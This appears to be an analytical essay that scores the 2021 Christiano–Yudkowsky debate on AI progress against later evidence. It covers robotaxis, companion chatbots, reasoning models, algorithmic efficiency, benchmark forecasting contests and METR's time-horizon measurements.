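The outcome was the one he thought most likely. The table also shows that he thought wide availability for Waymo was over six times as likely if Tesla succeeded, although he set a slightly lower bar in that case. By the end of 2025, the link between the two companies looked weak. Waymo had added Austin and Atlanta and given more than 14 million rides in a year, up from about 4 million in 2024, while Tesla was still using monitors. Waymo relies on lasers, radar, cameras and detailed maps, and opens one area at a time. Tesla uses cameras and aims for a car that can drive anywhere, so progress by one company doesn't mean that the other's method works.

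By the end of February 2026, Waymo was also carrying at least some members of the public in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, which brought it to five of the ten largest cities. On that count, the 10% event happened about 14 months late.

None of this favors Yudkowsky over Christiano, because Yudkowsky gave no probabilities for either company. It does bear on his argument, made in September, that an AI able to drive cars still couldn't put them on the roads unless it could also manipulate bureaucrats. California regulators did suspend the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. But California also let Waymo charge for driverless rides, and Texas had allowed driverless cars since 2017. Tesla's main obstacle in 2024 was that its software wasn't good enough.

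Yudkowsky also said that a company about to end the world could use the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but that the world would end before the car went on sale. Christiano answered that self-driving cars would very likely be in wide use by then. Neither gave a date. Waymo's growth makes Christiano's prediction more plausible, but at the end of 2025 most Americans still couldn't hire a driverless car where they lived.

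### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots act as a friend, romantic partner or fictional character. Yudkowsky had the impression that they would earn $1 billion a year before AI could drive freely on ordinary roads. Christiano said he would be "pretty surprised" if they reached $1 billion before self-driving cars reached $10 billion. Yudkowsky worried about the $10 billion figure because existing self-driving technology might earn that much in a lightly regulated niche without being able to drive everywhere.

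Companion chatbots became popular but earned little. The analytics firm Appfigures reported in August 2025 that people had downloaded companion apps 220 million times and spent $221 million on them, or about a dollar per download. It expected the apps to earn about $120 million in 2025. Character.AI, one of the best-known services, had around 20 million monthly users. A Common Sense Media survey in 2025 found that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion.

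Those revenue figures cover only phone apps and leave out people who use general chatbots for company. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use, published in September 2025, found that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% were games or role play. If companionship brought in the same combined share of OpenAI's consumer income, 2.3%, it would add roughly $220 million in 2025, for a total of about $340 million. Adult chatbot websites publish few figures and could add much more, but the documented total is only about a third of $1 billion.

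Yudkowsky also said he wouldn't be surprised if companion chatbots were already earning over $1 billion a year in China in 2021. That now looks unlikely. MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the popular companion app Talkie, reported about $53 million in revenue from all its products in the first nine months of 2025.

Self-driving cars were even further from their $10 billion threshold. At about $20 a ride, Waymo's 14 million rides in 2025 would have brought in $280 million, less than 3% of that amount. Chinese robotaxi companies also carried many passengers, but at low fares. So neither man's comparison had a winner by the end of 2025.

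By a rough comparison of growth rates, Yudkowsky was narrowly ahead. Waymo's rides had increased about 3.5-fold in a year, and income from companion apps had grown by roughly two-thirds. If both trends continued, companion apps would reach $1 billion in just over two years, and Waymo would reach $10 billion in just under three. A modest change in either rate would reverse the order.

Christiano expected technical change to come first and social change to determine the pace afterward, with large differences between countries. He had no strong view on whether a mediocre product might attract many users because it was easy to try. Companion chatbots before 2026 fit that description fairly well, with hundreds of millions of downloads and few paying customers.

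In September Yudkowsky had sketched a future, ten years out, in which "anime waifus" were a hundred-billion-dollar industry and a growing source of moral panic. The panic had begun by October 2024, when a mother sued Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide. A year later California passed a law on companion chatbots, and Character.AI announced that it would stop minors from holding open-ended chats. xAI released a product like the one Yudkowsky described, a flirtatious anime character called Ani, in July 2025. But the industry would have to double about eight times in six years to grow from $340 million to $100 billion.

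| Forecast | Outcome | Which view gains |
|---|---|---|
| Text translation in 2024 matches a good bilingual typist | Right for major languages, perhaps too cautious | Neither |
| Translated speech is slower and costlier | Right | Neither |
| Ordinary video calls lack translation | Wrong for captions, mostly right for speech | Neither |
| Google has a fairly large lead | Wrong on quality in 2024, right in 2025 | Yudkowsky, very slightly |
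| Translation costs $0.01 a word | Far too high, even after Christiano's revision | Neither |
| Translation earns tens of millions of dollars a year | Too low | Neither |
| Translation's value grows nearer 2x than 10x a year | Probably right, but poorly measured | Christiano, slightly |
| Tesla has full self-driving in 2024 (1/3) | Did not happen; Brier score 0.11 | Neither |
| Waymo is in a lot of cities if Tesla succeeds (2/3) | Condition not met | Neither |
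| Waymo is in half of big US cities if Tesla fails (10%) | Did not happen by 2024; Brier score 0.01 | Neither |
| Companions earn $1 billion before cars drive everywhere (Yudkowsky) | Undecided at the end of 2025 | Neither yet |
| Self-driving earns $10 billion before companions earn $1 billion (Christiano) | Undecided at the end of 2025 | Neither yet |

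## New methods, scaling and who makes the advances

Before they turned to products on 4 November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky spent a day arguing over whether a research result showed a small team leaping past a leading laboratory with a new idea. Language models have since provided better tests of whether such leaps happen, because outsiders can usually tell who developed each large improvement and what it built on.

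### EfficientZero

EfficientZero learned Atari games from about two hours of play, and Yudkowsky at first thought it had falsified Christiano's view. He considered it important because he believed DeepMind had put substantial effort into the problem and because he saw this line of research as the main route to AGI.

EfficientZero was an improved version of DeepMind's MuZero, which learns a model of a game and uses it to search ahead before choosing a move. MuZero's model learned from only a few numbers per frame, such as rewards and estimates of future success. EfficientZero also predicted its own internal description of the next frame, then compared the prediction with the description it computed once the frame arrived, which gave it hundreds more numbers to learn from. An academic program called SPR had used a similar technique in 2020 without MuZero's search, so EfficientZero mostly combined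 two existing methods.

After Gwern estimated the gain at only about fourfold, in line with earlier years, Yudkowsky agreed that fourfold over two years is "standard software improvement speed" and doesn't challenge Christiano's view. DeepMind's own paper on similar methods tested MuZero with SPR's trick added, and the combination learned about twice as efficiently as MuZero alone. The researcher Beth Barnes had wondered why DeepMind hadn't tried something so obvious, so she asked a friend there. The friend said DeepMind had tried it before it focused on learning from little data, found that it didn't help, and then ignored it for a while.

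Christiano later listed three things his view had made more likely: the gain was close to the earlier trend, outsiders had not pulled ahead of DeepMind, and DeepMind had not cared much about this measure. If only one of the three had held, he would have moved toward Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky replied, "you win a Bayes point".

It was a small point, partly because Christiano had seen the paper before he gave his opinion, although the evidence about DeepMind came afterwards. The size of the gain was also uncertain. The paper's first author told Yudkowsky that the team lacked the resources to measure it systematically. Even if DeepMind had made a comparable effort and failed, Christiano would have given a new project a 10 to 20% chance of making big progress, so a real leap would have surprised him but not refuted his view.

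In the same exchange, Yudkowsky said that a tenfold improvement could be enough to cause trouble, but that trouble was more likely to start when some step went from impossible to possible with a lot of computing power. In his example, Google Brain publishes a technique that looks like a 20% improvement, and another project adapts it to make an AI that keeps learning as it runs.

### Mainstream work and crowded fields

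Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view depended on AGI coming from mainstream research and not from research "in a weird corner". Christiano said it did depend on something like this. He ranked several fields from least to most crowded: learning Atari from little play, language modeling in 2016, computer vision in 2014, language modeling in 2021 and computer vision in 2021. He expected work on anything close to transformative AI to be far more crowded than any of these. He thought even language modeling in 2021 was three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the semiconductor industry.

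He also said that a big AI application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would count against his view, and that a single example would matter more the closer the application was to transformative AI.

Christiano argued that investors don't wait for a method to become the best. He said a new method within a factor of four of the best one on tasks people care about would already make many people "extremely excited". A commenter objected that a new idea can greatly change the rate of progress even if its first version is hardly better than existing systems. Christiano accepted that new technologies appear, but he argued that in an important field people notice a new one and invest in it while it is still worse, so observers can see its performance approach that of the old one before passing it.

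The forecast concerns transformative AI, so the period to 2025 can't settle it. We can only check whether the main advances of those years came from the crowded part of the field. Even if they did, that wouldn't count much against Yudkowsky. Karnofsky asked him whether he expected a group with $1 million to $10 million a year to far surpass laboratories that spend over $1 billion. Yudkowsky said this was possible on his view but wasn't what he mainly expected, because many of the interesting recent results had come from people using huge amounts of computing power.

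**Instruction tuning.** GPT-3 was trained only to continue text, so it might answer a question with a list of similar questions. Instruction tuning trains such a model further to do what the user asks. Google researchers published one version in September 2021, and OpenAI announced its own, InstructGPT, in January 2022. OpenAI's contractors wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked the model's own answers. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings and used its predictions as the reward for training the first model further. Christiano had helped develop this use of human rankings in 2017 and was a co-author of the InstructGPT paper.

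OpenAI's evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of GPT-3, even though GPT-3 had 175 billion. The extra training for the largest InstructGPT model used only a small amount of computing power, less than 2% of what GPT-3 had needed.

Instruction tuning bears on a threshold that Christiano gave in the September discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky. He said he would count it as evidence for Yudkowsky if a new method improved a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, as much as making the model ten times larger, on tasks that ought to be valuable. He added that he expected perhaps one innovation of that size for any important task. Instruction tuning doesn't make a model better at predicting ordinary text, so it doesn't meet the threshold as worded. It did improve usefulness far more than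 a tenfold increase in size would have. But it came from a leading laboratory after years of published work, as Christiano expected advances to.

**Reasoning training.** In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which the model generated many chains and training made the successful ones more likely. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam, in a single attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

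The ideas behind reasoning models were already public. Google researchers showed in January 2022 that language models solve more problems if they write out intermediate steps. Two months later, a group from Stanford and Google trained a model on its own written reasoning, using the chains that had reached correct answers. By 2024 OpenAI had billions of dollars from Microsoft, and several rivals were working on reasoning. More effort was going into the field than had gone into all language modeling in 2021, as Christiano's forecast requires.

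The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, four months after the o1 preview. R1 solved 79.8% of the same AIME problems, slightly more than the latest o1, and DeepSeek charged about one twenty-seventh as much for its output. DeepSeek also published its method. In one experiment, DeepSeek gave a model no worked examples and rewarded it mainly for correct final answers, and the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71%.

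DeepSeek's reported cost of $5.6 million for V3, the model underlying R1, made the company look more like an outsider than it was. The figure covers only the final training run, at assumed rental prices, and leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of chips. The hedge fund behind DeepSeek had owned about 10,000 AI chips before the company existed. V3 was still very efficient to train, taking 2.8 million hours of chip time against 31 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which had come out five months earlier and was weaker on most tests. Dario Amodei argued that V3 was roughly on the existing trend, since it cost less than American models seven to ten months older and came close to matching them. Investors were more surprised, and Nvidia lost 17% of its market value in a day.

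DeepSeek's quick success supports the gradualist view that a valuable lead attracts competitors who soon catch up, though Nvidia's lead in chips did not follow this pattern. It fits less well with Christiano's claim that large coalitions systematically beat small ones, because a company with a few hundred employees had nearly caught up with OpenAI. However, DeepSeek was following an approach that OpenAI had already shown to work.

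Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, was probably the closest thing to an advance from a weird corner. Keller Jordan, then working outside the large laboratories, developed it in 2024 for an informal contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, reported in February 2025 that Muon needed roughly half as much computing power as the usual method, and later used a version of it to train its Kimi K2 model. Outsiders can therefore still contribute, but Christiano had called a gain of this size "par for the course" after people at Google had thought about architectures for a while.

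On the whole, the record supports Christiano's account of where advances come from, but it provides less evidence about their size. Instruction tuning and reasoning training both quickly made models much more useful, and he had expected such innovations to be rare.

### GPT-3 and shallow patterns

Yudkowsky had a separate reason to doubt that larger language models would lead smoothly to general intelligence. He thought GPT-3 had learned many shallow patterns and lacked something deeper. He and Ngo tried to establish what this view ruled out. Yudkowsky said AI could now do "a subhumanly shallow kind of thinking" and would soon do more of it than all of humanity. He compared GPT-3's fluent sentences about economics to a calculator's perfect arithmetic, and said neither had much to do with a talent for science.

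He did count GPT-3 as some evidence for the views of Amodei and Christiano, because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction of its success. But GPT-3 did not convince him that the same design could reach human-level performance if scaled to 300 trillion parameters and trained on 10 trillion samples. Nobody has tried exactly that. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, but had only 671 billion parameters, about one 450th of his figure.

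Ngo objected that memorizing patterns and general intelligence lie on a continuous spectrum. In an earlier exchange with Yudkowsky, he argued that a system has to understand patterns more abstractly to keep memorizing more of them. If so, "shallow" describes a position on a scale, and further training can move a model along it.

Ngo and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a test. Ngo suggested that a later GPT might hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky said it could do this by paraphrasing arguments from the internet, and that the ability would not help it do science or invent a handaxe. He asked whether its arguments would be ones that no professor had ever made. Ngo thought this was a very high standard, since most professors might not meet it either.

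Ngo did get one clear prediction from Yudkowsky, and it has done badly. Ngo expected AI without much general intelligence to become better at scientific research than people of low intelligence, whom they had been calling village idiots. Yudkowsky suspected that such AI would reach its limits below that level, which Ngo called a strong prediction. By 2025 language models had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write and improve programs, had found a way to multiply certain four-by-four matrices in 48 steps, one fewer than the general method that had been the best since 1969. The system relied heavily on automated checks, but the method was new.

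Yudkowsky could answer that these systems have considerable general intelligence. In that case, general intelligence arrived over several years, in products that millions of people used, and the world did not end soon after. That answer would defend his prediction about shallow systems but count against his expectation that the central component of intelligence would suddenly "start working".

His view allowed for more AI progress in mathematics. He told Ngo that he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends", but not with something designing nanomachinery. An AI proof of a famous conjecture therefore wouldn't count against him, although he didn't predict one.

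### Whether reasoning training was more than "Stack More Layers"

Yudkowsky called making the same kind of model larger "Stack More Layers". He told Christiano and Cotra that if GPT-style systems stopped improving and needed "any architectural innovation" to get much further, this would favor his view that humans differ in kind from their ape ancestors. Christiano replied that "any" was a silly bar, because OpenAI had already changed how GPT-3 kept its internal numbers in range. Yudkowsky said such a change didn't count, but the transformer, the design underlying all GPT models, did. He did not want to give a fuller list because he feared helping someone build dangerous AI.

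Christiano didn't think GPT-3 lacked a "core of generality". He agreed that it often seemed not to understand what was going on, but he expected this to go away with more layers and "maybe changing loss", meaning a different training objective. Yudkowsky also expected it to go away before the end, but only after a big architectural innovation. As Christiano and colleagues continued, Christiano proposed five changes and Yudkowsky rated them:

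| Proposed change | Yudkowsky's rating | Closest development by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up relevant text in a much longer input | Borderline, but big if the input became 100 times longer | Gemini 1.5 accepted about 500 times as much text as GPT-3, by undisclosed means |
| Layers that solve optimization problems internally | Big | None known in leading models |
| Reusing earlier results and sharing weights between layers | Not big, compared with an earlier design | Not a standard feature of leading models |
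| Random internal actions trained by reinforcement | "Sounds large" | Reasoning training, in part |
| Mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model at a time | Tempted to call it small | DeepSeek-V3 and many others |

Christiano said that by these standards the field was already making more than one big change a year. Yudkowsky answered that big changes are easy to try, but finding one that works is much harder. They agreed that neither would have predicted the transformer's importance. Christiano then suggested asking whether future models would stay on the transformer's scaling trend, with new ideas as helpful as perhaps 10 to 100 times as much computing power, or would be radically better.

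GPT-4 showed that Christiano was right about this. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most one ten-thousandth as much computing power. Yudkowsky had not bet against the trend in loss, but he guessed in November 2021 that stacking more layers had basically stopped improving the quality of real output at GPT-3's level. He had heard that GPT-4 would not be much larger than GPT-3, and he thought this was the obvious explanation. His guess was wrong, because GPT-4 was plainly better at following arguments and instructions, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used nearly 70 times as much computing power for it as for GPT-3.

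Yudkowsky acknowledged this soon after GPT-4's release in March 2023, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the model had got further than he expected from stacking transformer layers, though he pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed its design. He had changed his mind enough that he could no longer rule out GPT-6 ending the world. This is his clearest concession about language models, and it concerns a model that predates reasoning training.

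It is harder to decide whether reasoning training counts as the innovation he had in mind. The table contains the best argument that it does. In reasoning training, a model makes random choices of words, and reinforcement strengthens the choices that lead to correct answers. This resembles the fourth change, which Yudkowsky thought sounded large before anyone knew it would matter. However, Christiano was describing actions inside the network, while a reasoning model writes its steps as text and reads them back.

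Later results also suggest that making models larger had become, on its own, a slow way to improve reasoning. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was the company's largest model yet but had no reasoning training. It solved 37% of the AIME problems, while o3-mini, a small reasoning model, solved 87%. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had told Reuters three months earlier that the gains from scaling up the first stage of training had plateaued. Epoch AI estimated that, on some benchmarks, reasoning models were probably as big an advance in method as the transformer, which was Yudkowsky's example of an architectural innovation.

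On the other reading, reasoning training changed how developers trained the network but not its architecture. Christiano had named a change of training objective as the one addition that might be needed. In November 2021 he also wrote that more layers, known training methods and simple ways of using more computing power when answering would continuously improve reasoning, including theorem-proving. That is a fair description of what happened, except that he thought such systems would not reach human level within five years, and they won Olympiad gold in less than four.

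Scaling was also still working. GPT-4.5 solved four times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o. It also passed a five-minute Turing test in a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, where judges chatted with it and a person at the same time and picked it as the human 73% of the time. The test was much easier than the hour-long ones Christiano and Yudkowsky had discussed.

Read literally, Yudkowsky's remark therefore favors Christiano, because GPT-style systems kept improving without a new architecture. The idea behind the remark did somewhat better, since a new ingredient gave models an ability they had been gaining only slowly from size alone. The new ingredient also resembles his example of a step that suddenly becomes possible with enough computing power. But it did not give one developer a lasting lead, and performance kept rising steadily as developers spent more on it.

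Yudkowsky had also allowed for this. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* reports that he privately said a future GPT plus "a few other things" could lead to an AI that threatened human existence. In an earlier conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky discussed his mistake in 2008 of focusing on self-improvement and overlooking how much AI could gain from sheer computing power. He thought it entirely reasonable to suspect another surprising revolution before AGI.

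In 2025 he still expected more new ingredients. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Nate Soares of MIRI, includes a fictional story about an AI that destroys humanity. That AI has a better long-term memory than the models of the time, gains more from running on many chips at once, and does most of its reasoning without human language.

### Computing power for a fixed task

Christiano made a more measurable forecast about methods in September 2021. He cited an OpenAI study of the computing power needed to train a program to a fixed standard of image recognition. The amount needed had halved every 16 months from 2012 to 2019, which means it fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. He predicted that it would also tend to fall by less than a factor of two a year on other tasks.

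Epoch AI's central estimates are higher. Its 2022 study of image recognition found a halving time of nine months (95% confidence interval: 4 to 25 months). Its 2024 study of language models, which used results from 2012 to 2023, found eight months (interval: 5 to 14 months). Gundlach and colleagues at MIT reexamined the language-model estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by testing individual innovations. The table converts these results into yearly factors.

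| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing power | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, images | 1.7-fold | Not given |
| Epoch AI, images | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Epoch AI, language | 2.8-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small language models | Less than 1.5-fold | Not given |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest language models | 2.2-fold | Not given |

Both of Epoch AI's intervals include values below two, so they don't rule out Christiano's forecast, but his threshold is near the low end of the interval for language. Most of the data also predate his forecast. More recent work also suggests faster progress than he forecast. *The Price of Progress* (2025), also from MIT, attributes a roughly threefold yearly fall in the cost of running models to better methods. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the overall improvement in training was about fourfold a year.

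Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gain for large models came from a single change, replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer. The other innovations together gave a gain of less than a factor of 100 over 11 years. Christiano had told Yudkowsky that a well-tuned LSTM needed only about three times as much computing power as a transformer, and Yudkowsky asked whether the two converged at larger scales. In the MIT experiments, the transformer's advantage instead grew as models got bigger. A smooth average can therefore hide one very large innovation, as Yudkowsky suspected, although the full benefit of this one took years of scaling to appear.

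Christiano's forecast was probably too low for leading language models, but closer than the only alternative Yudkowsky offered. Yudkowsky suggested that twice as much hardware might bring AGI about three months closer, while Christiano guessed about a year. If we read these figures as the time better methods take to halve the computing power needed, Epoch AI's estimate of eight months is nearer to Christiano's. Yudkowsky was thinking mainly of the period just before AGI, though he expected the advantage of software over hardware to become visible earlier.

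There are some signs of this. A 2025 study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers, based on many benchmarks, found faster progress than earlier work, though the results were broadly consistent. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. A 60-fold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability would mean a halving time of two months, closer to Yudkowsky's three than to Christiano's twelve. But Scher measured how much compute later developers needed to match an ability that already existed, and they can train on the output of stronger models. This reduces the compute needed to catch up more than the compute needed to build the first model with a new ability.

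## Whether benchmark progress was smooth

Progress can be measured by the computing power a fixed ability requires, or by how the best models' scores rise on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. On the first night of their debate, Christiano told Yudkowsky that models become more useful "in a pretty smooth way" with each doubling of scale or year of research. He also expected that on many tasks AI would take years to go from the level of a weak human performer to that of the best. Yudkowsky expected "various jumps" in what Codex could do. A week later, in the log with Christiano and colleagues, he forecast more generally that AI would take less and less time to go from first succeeding at a narrow task to beating the best humans, as it had from chess to Go.

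"Smooth" can mean that progress is continuous, predictable or slow. Progress is continuous if successive models fill in the levels between a low score and a high one, predictable if forecasters could have drawn the curve beforehand, and slow if people have years to react between one level and the next. An epidemic that doubles every three days is continuous and fairly predictable, but not slow. Yudkowsky conceded continuity from the start, writing in his live reply to Christiano's essay, in the log of 14 September, that one can always find some step in the process that is continuous on some level. Benchmarks can therefore distinguish his view from Christiano's only on predictability and speed.

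### How far AlphaZero was ahead of trend

Cotra thought that strong upward breaks in benchmark trends should count in Yudkowsky's favor, even if he didn't want to bet on any particular one. This formula expresses Christiano's measure of a trend break, which he had applied to AlphaZero earlier that day:

trend break = (gain ÷ earlier gain per year) − years elapsed

For AlphaZero's gain of 3,200 Elo points in about five years, against an earlier 200 a year, it gives:

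3,200 ÷ 200 − 5 = 11 years

Christiano's deductions for hardware and inflated ratings first brought this down to seven to nine years, before he settled on ten.

Yudkowsky distrusted the first version of this calculation, which measured progress in stones, the unit of handicap in Go. He worried that somebody had searched in hindsight for a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable. Christiano answered that he used "stone" only to mean a fixed number of Elo points, about 230, and that the graph he had posted dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. That settled the matter for Go, but the same suspicion is harder to dismiss for language models, because researchers test them on hundreds of benchmarks and so have many measures to choose from.

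### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

The best early test of predictability began a month before the debate. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks in each of the next four Junes. Two of them tested language models. MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU of multiple-choice questions from exams at high-school to professional level. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) reports the first results:

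| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| CIFAR-10 with deliberately misleading images | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

Both language results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU, but it doesn't explain the miss on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid a respected forecasting group, Samotsvety, for an unrestricted forecast of the MATH score in 2026, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

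MATH was too new to have an earlier rate of progress, but the Hypermind forecasts can stand in for one. The forecasters expected 31% in June 2024 and 52% in June 2025, so they thought a score of 50.3% would come almost three years later than it did. That score came from Minerva, a Google language model trained further on mathematical text. The size of the surprise depended heavily on timing, because Google announced Minerva on the day the forecasts came due. If they had come due a day earlier, when the best score was about 7%, the forecasters would have looked too optimistic.

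In Google's paper on Minerva, versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters solved 14%, 28% and 34% of the problems with one attempt at each, so performance rose fairly steadily with size. But without the extra mathematical training, the largest model solved only 9%, less than the smallest Minerva, which was about one 70th of its size. Christiano had said that any big break in the relation between a model's size and its performance would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view, and this looks like one. He could answer that few people had worked on the benchmark yet and that he expected large gains in neglected areas. Training a model on relevant text was also an obvious thing to try.

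In September 2021, Cotra proposed a bet on MATH and was surprised that Yudkowsky wouldn't bet on scores rising faster than Christiano expected. Yudkowsky worried, as he had with the Olympiad, that he and Christiano might be extrapolating the same trend. He also said he wouldn't necessarily expect a trend to break if a benchmark already had two years of data. He would probably have won the first year's bet, unless Christiano's forecast had been far higher than the professionals'.

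Forecasts improved after the shock. Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023, and his *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Metaculus community did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH about right but again missed MMLU badly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the superforecasters initially gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% by 2024, because they had overlooked Minerva.

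By 2025 large misses had become less common. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* identifies one clear exception, Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges on which the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some of the forecasters who explained their answers had relied on the benchmark looking hard instead of extrapolating its existing trend. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on hacking. These results support Christiano's method of extrapolating trends more than his view that progress is gradual. Extrapolation worked well for benchmarks with a few years of data and poorly for one that had just appeared.

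### METR's time horizons

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because models soon answer nearly everything correctly. In March 2025, METR, a Berkeley research group that tests AI for dangerous abilities, introduced a longer-lasting measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%, measured by how long they take a human rather than the AI.

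METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as a task's length. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a logistic curve to the results. If the curve uses the logarithm of task length, it can be written as:

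chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model has a 50% chance of success on a task as long as its horizon, but this is an average over very different tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

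METR first found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the estimates after increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and doubling the number that take a person eight hours or more. The table gives the doubling times and the yearly growth they imply.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
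|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

By Christiano's formula, the best models were about ten months ahead of trend in November 2025. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which is 6.5 doublings in 2.7 years. At one doubling every 196 days, that would have taken 3.5 years. But the 196-day rate includes the fast recent years, which makes the break look smaller. From GPT-2 in 2019, which had a horizon of about two seconds, to GPT-4, the doubling time was about 220 days. At that rate, Opus 4.5 was 15 months ahead. Both figures are much smaller than the ten years for AlphaZero.

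Progress was less even over shorter periods. The horizon of OpenAI's main models grew by only about half a doubling in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, to about five minutes by METR's estimate. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), Lee gives 40 minutes for o1, which OpenAI released in full in December 2024. That is three doublings in the seven months after GPT-4o. The long-run trend line passes through both the slow period and the fast one.

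Researchers disagree about why growth sped up and whether it will last. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that growth sped up because companies were rapidly increasing the share of computing power they devoted to reinforcement learning, and that it should slow in 2026 or 2027 once that share is large. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* expects growth to speed up on software tasks that are easy to check. A model that can notice and recover from its own mistakes can keep going, so each doubling of the horizon should be easier than the last. METR found that a steady exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that shoots up toward infinity.

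The first results of 2026 were evidence against a slowdown. Cotra, a gradualist in 2021, had forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, which was already somewhat above the long-run trend. She reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had already reached about 12 hours. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon was roughly 16 hours according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR warned at the same time that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

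Individual points are too uncertain to support strong conclusions. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the latest acceleration was real. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the others. The January revision cut one GPT-4 model's horizon by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made progress since 2023 look about 20% faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in kind from the old ones.

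A more basic criticism is that METR's tasks are too tidy. They are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be graded automatically, whereas ordinary work depends on colleagues, context and judgment. METR acknowledges that models do worse on messier tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that horizons in real work are much shorter. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is a serious objection to using METR's hours to forecast what AI can do in a workplace. It matters less for comparing models on the same tasks, but it suggests that the benchmark may overstate how fast AI's usefulness grew, and Christiano was forecasting usefulness.

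### One scale for many benchmarks

When Christiano proposed measuring the speed of AI progress, Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis of the graph would even be. The Epoch Capabilities Index is one answer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical framework of this kind, which places models and benchmarks on a single scale even when different models have taken different tests. A related model that Epoch AI uses for mathematics questions shows how it works:

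chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The model's ability is θ, the question's difficulty is b, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. If a is 2 and ability starts two units below the difficulty and rises by one unit a year, the score on questions of that difficulty would be 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98% in successive years. Although ability improves at a constant rate, the score rises by 10 points in the first and last intervals and by 38 points in each of the two between.

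Christiano had anticipated this, saying that performance on hard problems tends to stay flat for a while and rise later, so one should look at a range of difficulties. The combined scale covers such a range, and the framework doesn't assume any particular path over time. But the scale's units are a convention, and stretching its upper part would turn a straight line into an accelerating one.

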